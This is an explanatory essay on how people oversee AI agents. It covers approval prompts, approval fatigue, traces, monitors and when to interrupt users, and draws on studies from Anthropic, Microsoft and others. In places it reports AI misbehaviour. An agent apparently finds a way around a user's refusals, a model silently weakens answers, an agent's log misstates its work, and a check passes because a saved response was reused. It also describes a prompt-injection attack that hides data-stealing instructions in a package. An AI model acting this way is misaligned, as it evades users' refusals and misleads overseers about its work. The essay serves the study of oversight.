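Measuring attention requires showing people a prompt they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on a coding project in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

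The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved and allowed only six that a person had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
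| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the reviewer stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, so they did little to make up for its mistakes. Six cases are too few to estimate that 5% rate precisely.

Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands, so the reviewer's 89% is hard to interpret without a count of false alarms. The testers' 13.6% is easier to interpret, because a rate that low clearly isn't the result of refusing too many commands.

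Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

This decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main reason for the failures, because testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers all along. Anthropic's article doesn't report whether the experimenters chose the position of the planted command at random.

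The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. The project wasn't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

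Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful. They knew somebody was assessing them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look ordinary.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automatic reviewer the default for many users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic had already warned policymakers against requiring manual approval for every agent action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic could have chosen commands that its own reviewer handles well, and the article doesn't list the ones it used.

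I would not treat 13.6% as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects.

People would have more reason to look if their own files were at risk. But the study shows that people can still approve an action when they have a clear warning on the screen, unlimited time and a working "No" button.

The day after Anthropic published the study, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI agent security, agreed with its main point, that "confirmation fatigue is real" and automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that the reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

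Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a malicious tool that sends the user's data to an attacker. He doubts that any version of the automatic reviewer could prevent this. A person would do no better, because the approval prompt would show what looks like a routine download. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, so that a mistaken approval does less damage, whether it comes from a person or the reviewer.

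### Why people approve actions they would not want

Willison's example depends on the difference between a command and its effects. Users care about the effects, but the approval prompt usually shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. The researchers judged that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision. A few involved both problems.

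Long commands can be hard to follow. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in one file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to turn off future prompts for the editing command, which can rewrite other files too.

Short commands can hide even more. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run, and the user can learn almost nothing about that code from the prompt.

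People found the effects much easier to recognise. In reports that recorded when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. That share is probably too high, because people who never notice a problem rarely report it. Many who noticed immediately were still too late to undo all the harm. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a loss the user could not fully reverse.

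The 290 reports are most useful for showing how approvals go wrong. They can't show how often prompts fail, because there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a misplaced file. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its output.

Zhong and colleagues' solution is a file system called YoloFS, which lets users approve the effects of an agent's commands. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them. The agent can run a command, see which files it changed and undo a mistake without involving the user. YoloFS interrupts her during the run only for access that her rules don't already cover, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive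 side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, but the user could still reject them because YoloFS had held them back. The approach works because file changes can be delayed until the user reviews them. It is harder to apply to actions that usually can't be delayed, such as paying an airline.

Salerno and colleagues' study helps explain how people decide on permission requests when they can't see the effects. In its survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who said they read carefully is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command. The two groups were different, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read, or read carefully without understanding what they are allowing.

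Many respondents save effort by concentrating on requests that look risky. They said they check more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). These rules are sensible, but they depend on the prompt looking as dangerous as the action is, and the setup script would trigger neither.

A third of respondents also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. An agent might infer that its user is happy to allow similar actions when she was only tired or had a deadline.

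There is little sign that teaching people about the risks would, by itself, make them more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents presumably doesn't make developers careless. Those who rely heavily on agents may both hear more about their failures and have less patience for approval prompts, and the controls may not fully capture that reliance.

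Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Wu and colleagues caution that a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar or low-risk, so these percentages are not error rates.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny in four of the seven categories, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious developers may simply be more inclined to read diffs, but the suggestion fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that people need to see effects.

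### What a refusal controls

Even a user who catches the problem may not be able to prevent it by clicking "No". One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

Agents are often meant to look for another route after a refusal, which can be useful if the new route avoids the problem. But the user may be objecting only to one action, such as reading her password file, or to anything that requires her password. If the Lisbon traveller refuses a £212 payment to the airline because of the Friday dinner, the agent might conclude that the airline's website was the problem and book the same flight through a travel agency. Her refusal would then have stopped the payment to the airline without changing the choice of flight.

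When a user refuses an action in Claude Code, she can give a reason, and the agent takes it into account as it continues. If she gives no reason, the agent normally stops and waits. Either response is better than letting the agent guess, but explaining takes more effort than pressing "No", and the user has to do it in the middle of other work.

### Why plans draw more objections than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is probably right, but part of the gap arises because the two rates measure different things.

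According to Anthropic's documentation, the alternative to approving a plan in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Users who reject a plan are often revising it before they approve it, whereas pressing "No" on a command is more like stopping work. If users eventually approved every plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two rounds of changes for every three plans.

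A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user would refuse any single step 3% of the time, and would reject a plan if she disliked even one of its steps. If her objections to different steps were independent, she would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). This is only a rough illustration, because real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but it shows that the gap could appear even if she paid the same attention to every step.

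Still, there are good reasons to think people review plans better, and one is the information they have in front of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares the ways agents ask for approval.

That 2026 paper finds that abstract plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives the least.

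To judge a command, a user also has to know what it will do to her computer, whereas to judge a plan she mostly has to know what she wants. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. Only 34% said they do so because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. The user is best placed to recognise mistakes about what she wants, and a plan can reveal them before the agent has done any work, as a plan with the arrival time might have done for the Lisbon flight.

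The user also sees fewer plans than commands, so she can give each one more attention. If an agent asked people to approve a new plan every few minutes, they might start to treat plans as they now treat commands.

Anthropic's study planted the dangerous text in a permission prompt, so it did not measure how often people catch bad plans. Approving a plan also delegates more than approving a command. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan has the automatic reviewer check later actions, and the agent then chooses commands that the plan never listed. A sound plan can still fail because of a faulty command. In one of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, badly formed quotation marks in a command made it wipe an entire drive.

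## How does inspecting a decision differ from being told about it?

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent books the whole trip without asking, and she picks up her phone an hour later. Whether she finds a mistake depends on what the app shows her. She learns from a notice that the agent made a decision, but the notice doesn't let her check it. Inspecting the decision means examining what the agent decided, and the evidence and assumptions it used, closely enough to find an error. Products call several different features "transparency", and these features expose different mistakes.

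| What the app offers | What she sees | Errors it could expose | Errors she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Your trip is booked: Lisbon, Friday to Monday" | The wrong city or dates | The late arrival, the fare conditions, the false student discount |
| Stated reason | "I chose the cheapest flight that arrives before the ceremony" | The agent planned around the ceremony and ignored Friday's dinner | The student discount, unless the agent mentions it |
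| Full trace | Every page, form and message, perhaps 150 entries | Any recorded step, including the ticked student box | Whatever she skims past, and anything the agent never looked at |
| Evidence she can check | The fare rules, the submitted form and the couple's messages, each linked to the choice it bears on | A non-refundable fare, a false declaration, an overlooked message | Errors in choices that have no evidence attached |
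| A way to reverse the decision | A button to cancel or change the booking | None | All of them, unless something else alerts her |

A trace is easy to confuse with evidence because both can be long and detailed, but a trace is often the agent's own account of its work, and that account can be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a participant who had an agent add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart open in the browser held only two.

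Being able to reverse a decision gives the user no information about it, but it can make up for having too little information if an error will become obvious in time. If the hotel is an hour from the church, she will probably notice when she looks at a map, while she can still cancel.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

One decision a chatbot can make for its user is which model answers. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said it chose them because in tests they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had better resisted prompts designed to get round those guidelines. ChatGPT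 already had a router that chose between faster and slower models by default.

Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that on 27 September an investigation posted on X showed that some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In his statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a wider category than acute distress. The switch was temporary and applied message by message. ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

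That is very weak notice. A user has to suspect that the model was switched before she thinks to ask, and then she learns only the model's name. OpenAI had said publicly beforehand that some messages would be rerouted, but a user who read this still wouldn't know whether hers was.

Paying subscribers objected most to losing their choice of model. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield adds that users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. The Decoder reported complaints that the system was patronising, and that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's persona also triggered it. The evidence for those triggers comes from Lex's tests, so we can't tell from it how often ordinary messages were affected.

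A visible label would have answered the complaint about secrecy, but it would not have let users choose the model. In the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wanted to keep a chat on GPT-4o, an older model, but had no setting to do so.

OpenAI's argument for routing is better than any argument for hiding it. Someone in crisis may prefer the model that agrees with her most, so it is fair not to let her selection alone decide which model answers. A plain label with the model's name would avoid most of the embarrassment or upset that a banner about distress might cause. Neither OpenAI's post nor Turley's statement gives a reason for leaving such a label out.

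Some users apparently did see a message that GPT-5 had answered. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another forum post, reports such a message appearing while the menu still showed GPT-4o. So "only by asking" describes OpenAI's stated policy but may not match what every user sees.

The policy on emotional conversations has changed little. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from 3 October 2025 messages in these conversations went to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model trained to recognise distress, and ChatGPT would continue to name the active model when asked. In later entries, up to August 2026, OpenAI announced no visible label for these switches. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so subscribers who wanted to stay with it can no longer select it.

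Notice to users has improved more in other areas. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that its coding agent, Codex, sent requests flagged as a high cybersecurity risk to a less capable model, and that the company was still refining the notifications. By mid-2026, an OpenAI help page described a message that users see during extra cybersecurity and biology checks. They can wait for the check or retry with a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently.

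Anthropic made a similar change under pressure. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was giving some users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The restriction concerned the development of advanced language models, where a researcher who doesn't know an answer was weakened may conclude that her idea is bad. WinBuzzer (2026) reported Anthropic's apology on 11 June and its decision to send flagged requests visibly to another model.

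For its newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes an on-screen notice and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The user can switch back, or set the conversation to pause instead of moving to a weaker model.

This gives the user much better notice and some power to reverse the switch, but it still doesn't let her inspect the decision. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a sentence she never typed can trigger a switch, and a label doesn't identify that sentence. She also can't see what the original model would have answered, so she has little basis for deciding whether the switch was a mistake.

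### Finding errors in an agent's trace

Showing users everything an agent does is one way to let them inspect its decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, tested this approach in three studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. Its trace includes the plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

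In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes and ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so they don't measure how often participants missed a mistake.

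The aquarium task shows the difference. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

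Participants found the trace long and repetitive, particularly when they came back to it after doing something else. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three shorter displays for a second study, in which people judged whether a finished answer was correct:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation design explained the answer in a paragraph, with phrases linked to screenshots.
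- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

For the Lisbon trip, the flowchart would show the steps from reading the invitation to comparing flights to paying. The specification would have ticks beside "under £700" and "home by Monday", and below them it would list the assumption that she had no plans for Friday evening.

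| Design | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged right answers correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took over two minutes longer. It beat the flowchart by six judgements on wrong answers, but each design had its own tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the gap. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

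People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step. Reading the invitation, comparing fares and buying the cheapest ticket is a sensible way to book a flight, but in this case it would make the traveller miss dinner.

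But people also got lost when they couldn't see the process. They went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation design. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined these ideas in a new interface. It kept the full trace and added requirements and assumptions that the user could click to see the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

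The study reports effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, when participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second saving is roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

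| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For speed, it runs from a very large improvement to a slight slowdown. For accuracy, it includes a medium-sized loss and a large gain. Only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

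The small gain in accuracy is even less encouraging because the new interface doesn't appear to have helped participants catch more errors. They made 48 judgements with each interface, 24 of them about wrong answers. The published percentages and average ratings imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. The whole improvement came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary trace. With the new interface, participants also felt surer about the errors they missed.

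The ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it was met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant pointed out that they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

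The comparison may understate how much the interface helps, because participants had an open browser and many did the task themselves, which would narrow any difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, where a good summary might matter more. But a real product would have to generate the requirements and assumptions automatically, and would make mistakes that the researchers' handmade versions did not.

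### Checking the work and still missing the error

People in the Microsoft studies knew that their job was to judge the answer. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which participants had to complete tasks with an agent and decide for themselves how much to check. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks. The agent produced correct code in two tasks and a silent defect in another two, meaning code that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The other two tasks contained visible failures, where a check failed and a comment explained the problem.

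The experimenters warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, although Dissanayake and colleagues give no percentage. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants fixed 28, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

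Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things people call oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she checked the agent's work, which the study measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does to check, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether she finds the defect and fixes it. The silent defects show that someone can score well on the first two and fail the third.

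| How far participants got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, one by reading and editing the code directly. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work.

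One task asked for code that adds up what each gym member owes. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a cancelled charge is relevant to the task, but the code passes it. To expose the defect, the participant has to try a charge and an equal refund, and see that the total isn't zero. Evidence can therefore be genuine and easy to check but have no bearing on the mistake. In five cases, people produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

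The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. Beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, but experience with agents did not predict success.

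Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their ratings of their confidence. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of five when they fixed a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The difference held when each person's successes were compared with their own failures, but the ratings did not distinguish careful people from careless ones. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, against 5.8) and a larger share of that time not typing. Activity logs capture little of people's reading and thinking, so a product that measured oversight by counting clicks could rate careful inspection below careless inspection.

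A visible failure alerts people that something is wrong, and it seemed to make them look harder for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Success rates also rose from 27.8% in the first half of the session to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen which of their earlier solutions had failed. They checked more relevant things, though no more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

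### Showing only the choices that matter

If people look in the wrong places, an interface could direct them to the right ones. Instead of the full trace, it might show only the consequential choices that the agent made without telling the user, each linked to evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues test whether current models can pick out such choices. They call a model that does this a monitor. Their test, AgentMonBench, has three parts, each with 100 software examples.

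In the part called SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation. The monitor has to find where the code decides something that the remaining text leaves open, such as how a test scores unanswered questions. For SilentSwap, they changed the code so that it contradicted the documentation but still passed the existing tests. One change replaces an exact comparison of answers with a looser measure of similarity, which makes the score misleading.

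FeedbackTrace is closest to everyday use. It consists of real coding agent sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that caused the objection, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also propose organising the record into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program, without a language model, divides the record into pieces of evidence and notes where each came from. It groups pieces that belong to one activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its reply, and links related activities. The monitor reads the graph and decides what the user should verify.

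Eight models took the test. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had the best or joint-best result on each of these measures:

| Part | Measure (0 to 1) | Original record | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the unspecified choices without adding wrong ones | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining correctly what had changed | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| FeedbackTrace | Share of sessions in which it cited at least one right piece of evidence | 0.550 | 0.610 |

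The graph helped in most comparisons, usually modestly. Two other language models graded the first two measures, and their grades sometimes differed on whether the graph had helped a particular monitor. The third measure doesn't need such grading because it only compares the cited evidence with the reference answer. By that measure, the best monitors found nothing relevant in about four out of ten real sessions.

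Users most need help with long sessions, but these were also harder for the models. Without the graph, three of the models averaged 0.667 on the evidence measure for the shortest third of sessions and 0.422 for the longest third. The graph raised the average for the longest third by about 0.11.

A monitor also has to avoid flagging examples that don't need the user's attention. Sun and colleagues tested three models on sets in which half the examples contained a decision that deserved it. On real sessions, with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the examples with such a decision and 84% of those without one, so its alerts did little to distinguish the two. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively.

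Far fewer than half of sessions may contain such a decision. If one in ten did, GLM-5.3 would catch about five of the ten that mattered in 100 sessions and raise about 14 false alarms. Roughly three in four alerts would be unnecessary, and people would have good reason to start ignoring them, as they do with permission prompts.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one, the agent's check of an online service passed because it had reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. In another, a new method beat the old one after a larger search for good settings. Codex disclosed these problems only when the review was added. The examples show what a useful disclosure looks like, but five tasks built around known problems can't show how often the review would work. Codex carried out the review itself,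 so the user still depended on the agent's judgement of its own work.

AgentMonBench measures monitors and involved no users, so it is unknown whether people would catch more mistakes with such a list. The Microsoft results give some reason to doubt it. A short list of disclosed choices might reassure readers about whatever it omits, as the green ticks may have done. Two of Microsoft's participants worried that a display with few or no assumptions was probably leaving something out.

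A list of this kind would suit the Lisbon booking well if the monitor worked. The entry might read "I assumed you were free on Friday evening", with a link to the message about dinner. The traveller could see the mistake in seconds, without knowing about fare rules or web forms. Several of Microsoft's participants also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work that depended on it. That would mean a new search if the agent had only selected a flight, but she would be buying a second ticket if it had already paid.

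## When is it worth interrupting the user?

An agent that assumes the Lisbon traveller is free on Friday evening has three ways to proceed. It can buy the flight without mentioning the assumption, ask her before it buys, or buy first and report the assumption while she can still cancel. Asking takes up her time even when the assumption is correct. Reporting takes less of her time, but it comes too late if the ticket can't be cancelled.

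### Weighing a question against its cost

Designers of office software had to decide when to interrupt users long before AI agents could buy flights. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email a user opened and could add meetings mentioned in it to the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this. LookOut went ahead if the probability was above one threshold, did nothing if it was below a lower one, and asked the user if it was in between. Users could set both thresholds. The threshold for opening a calendar window should be higher when the user is deep in another task,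 because an unwanted window is then a bigger nuisance. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to their calendar, and had LookOut wait about that long before offering help.

With an agent, the user has already asked for the work, and the uncertainty is about whether she would object to a particular step. Six quantities then matter:

- q is the chance that the action is unwanted.
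- L is what the user loses if an unwanted action goes ahead.
- B is what she gains from a wanted one.
- c is the cost of interrupting her.
- d is the chance that she spots an unwanted action when asked.
- f is the chance that she wrongly refuses a wanted one.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected value is (1 − q)B − qL. If it asks, she pays c every time, loses L only when she misses the problem, and gains B only when she doesn't refuse by mistake. That gives (1 − q)(1 − f)B − q(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the agent should ask when:

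q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·B

The left side is the loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The rule assumes that a refused action brings neither gain nor loss. It also compares asking only with acting without asking, so when q is very high the agent also has to consider dropping the action, as LookOut did.

Suppose q is 1%, L is $500, c is $0.50 (a minute of time at $30 an hour) and f is zero. A user who gives every prompt her full attention prevents $5.00 of expected loss per prompt. At a d of 13.6%, the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, asking prevents $0.68, slightly more than the $0.50 it costs. At 5%, roughly the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts, it prevents $0.25, which is less than it costs. Asking breaks even when d is 10%.

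The dollar values are illustrative, and the values of d come from one study of coding commands. People might recognise a bad flight far more often than a bad command. Mistaken refusals also matter, even when they are rare. If wanted actions are worth $20 each and the user wrongly refuses one in a hundred, asking costs another $0.20 on average, which is enough to make asking not worthwhile at 13.6%.

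### Acting first and leaving room to undo

Reporting afterwards can also be worthwhile. Suppose the user has a 30% chance of noticing the problem in time to recover $450 of the $500, and reading the report costs her $0.10. The report saves her 1% × 30% × $450, or $1.35, on average, for a net gain of $1.25.

| What the agent does | Net gain over acting without telling her |
|---|---|
| Asks, and she always spots the problem | $4.50 |
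| Asks, and she spots it 13.6% of the time | $0.18 |
| Asks, and she spots it 5% of the time | −$0.25 |
| Acts and reports, with $450 recoverable | $1.25 |
| Acts and reports, with nothing recoverable | −$0.10 |

The 30% is also an assumption, but the advantage of reporting doesn't depend on it. If she noticed only 13.6% of problems afterwards, the report would still gain $0.51, because reading it is much cheaper than stopping to answer. With the original 30%, asking is better only if she spots more than 35% of problems when asked, or if she spots 13.6% and more than about $407 of the $500 is unrecoverable. If she can't undo the action at all, the report gains nothing and still costs her ten cents.

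An "undo" button can't always restore things exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition. If the agent tells the couple that the traveller lands at ten on Friday, they will still know this after the message is deleted.

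Restoring an old version can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, they erased that person's work along with the agent's. Merging the versions preserved edits to separate paragraphs but didn't resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, a refund returns the fare but can't recover a cheaper seat that sold out in the meantime.

Finding a mistake late wastes time even when every step is reversible, because the user has to locate the mistake and the agent has to redo the work that followed. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach to tasks with many steps. Its model estimates the time people spend confirming steps, finding errors and waiting for repeated work, and places checks to minimize the expected total. Checks should come earlier when steps are unreliable or repairs are slow.

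They compared this schedule with a single check at the end in a simulation where 48 people supervised shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them. But the model assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. In their preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials, so the best schedule for real users may differ.

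An agent that asked only before actions nobody can reverse might rarely need to interrupt the user. In its February 2026 analysis of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, though its own model did the classifying and about half the calls were software work. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 21.5% in the least reversible of five classes. The two figures are compatible because the first counts calls and the second counts tools, and an agent may read a hundred pages for each message it sends. The draft labels may still overstate how reversible the tools are. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, he rated 67 less reversible and six more reversible than in the draft.

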